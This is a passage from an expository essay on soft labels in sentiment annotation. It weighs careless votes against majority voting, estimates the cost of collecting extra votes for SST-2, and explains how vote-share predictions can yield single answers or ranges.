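Another objection is that soft labels preserve careless votes along with considered ones. If one worker in ten clicks at random between two labels, 5% of the votes on clear sentences will be wrong. With five votes per sentence, about 23% of clear sentences will then look disputed. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, though some of those contradictions are surely real changes of mind.

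A majority vote removes most isolated mistakes. Researchers who want to keep the individual votes can screen workers or ask them to review their answers, as VariErr did with sentence pairs. The 2025 competition used only the first round of VariErr data, collected before annotators had judged whether their reasons held up, so systems could earn credit for predicting labels that the annotators later rejected. The votes in DynaSent were probably not mostly noise, because they improved its models.

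Extra votes for a test set can be fairly inexpensive. Potts and colleagues paid 25 cents for ten sentences, or 2.5 cents a vote. At that rate, five votes on each of SST-2's 1,821 test sentences would cost about $230, and 92 votes on each would cost about $4,200, before the platform's fees. Fairer pay would raise both figures, and whole IMDb reviews take much longer to read. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several language models first and sending people only the texts on which the models disagree. This saves money, but those texts are unusually difficult, so researchers also need votes on a random sample to draw conclusions about the whole corpus.

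### When an application needs one answer

Many programs need a single answer. A model that predicts vote shares can still give one by choosing the label with the largest share, and its user can also set a stricter rule. A distributor might put a critic's sentence on a film poster only if the model predicts that at least 80% of readers would take it as praise. The distributor would reject "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster" using the model that predicts 60% and accept it using the model that predicts 99%, though both predictions count as correct when the label is "positive".

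Other users need an overall figure, such as the share of positive reviews. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts have no clear label. If, out of 100 reviews, 60 are clearly positive, 25 are clearly negative and 15 could reasonably be either, the share of positive reviews lies between 60% and 75%. When many texts are ambiguous, the range becomes too wide to be useful, and clearer labelling rules would help more than another way of counting.
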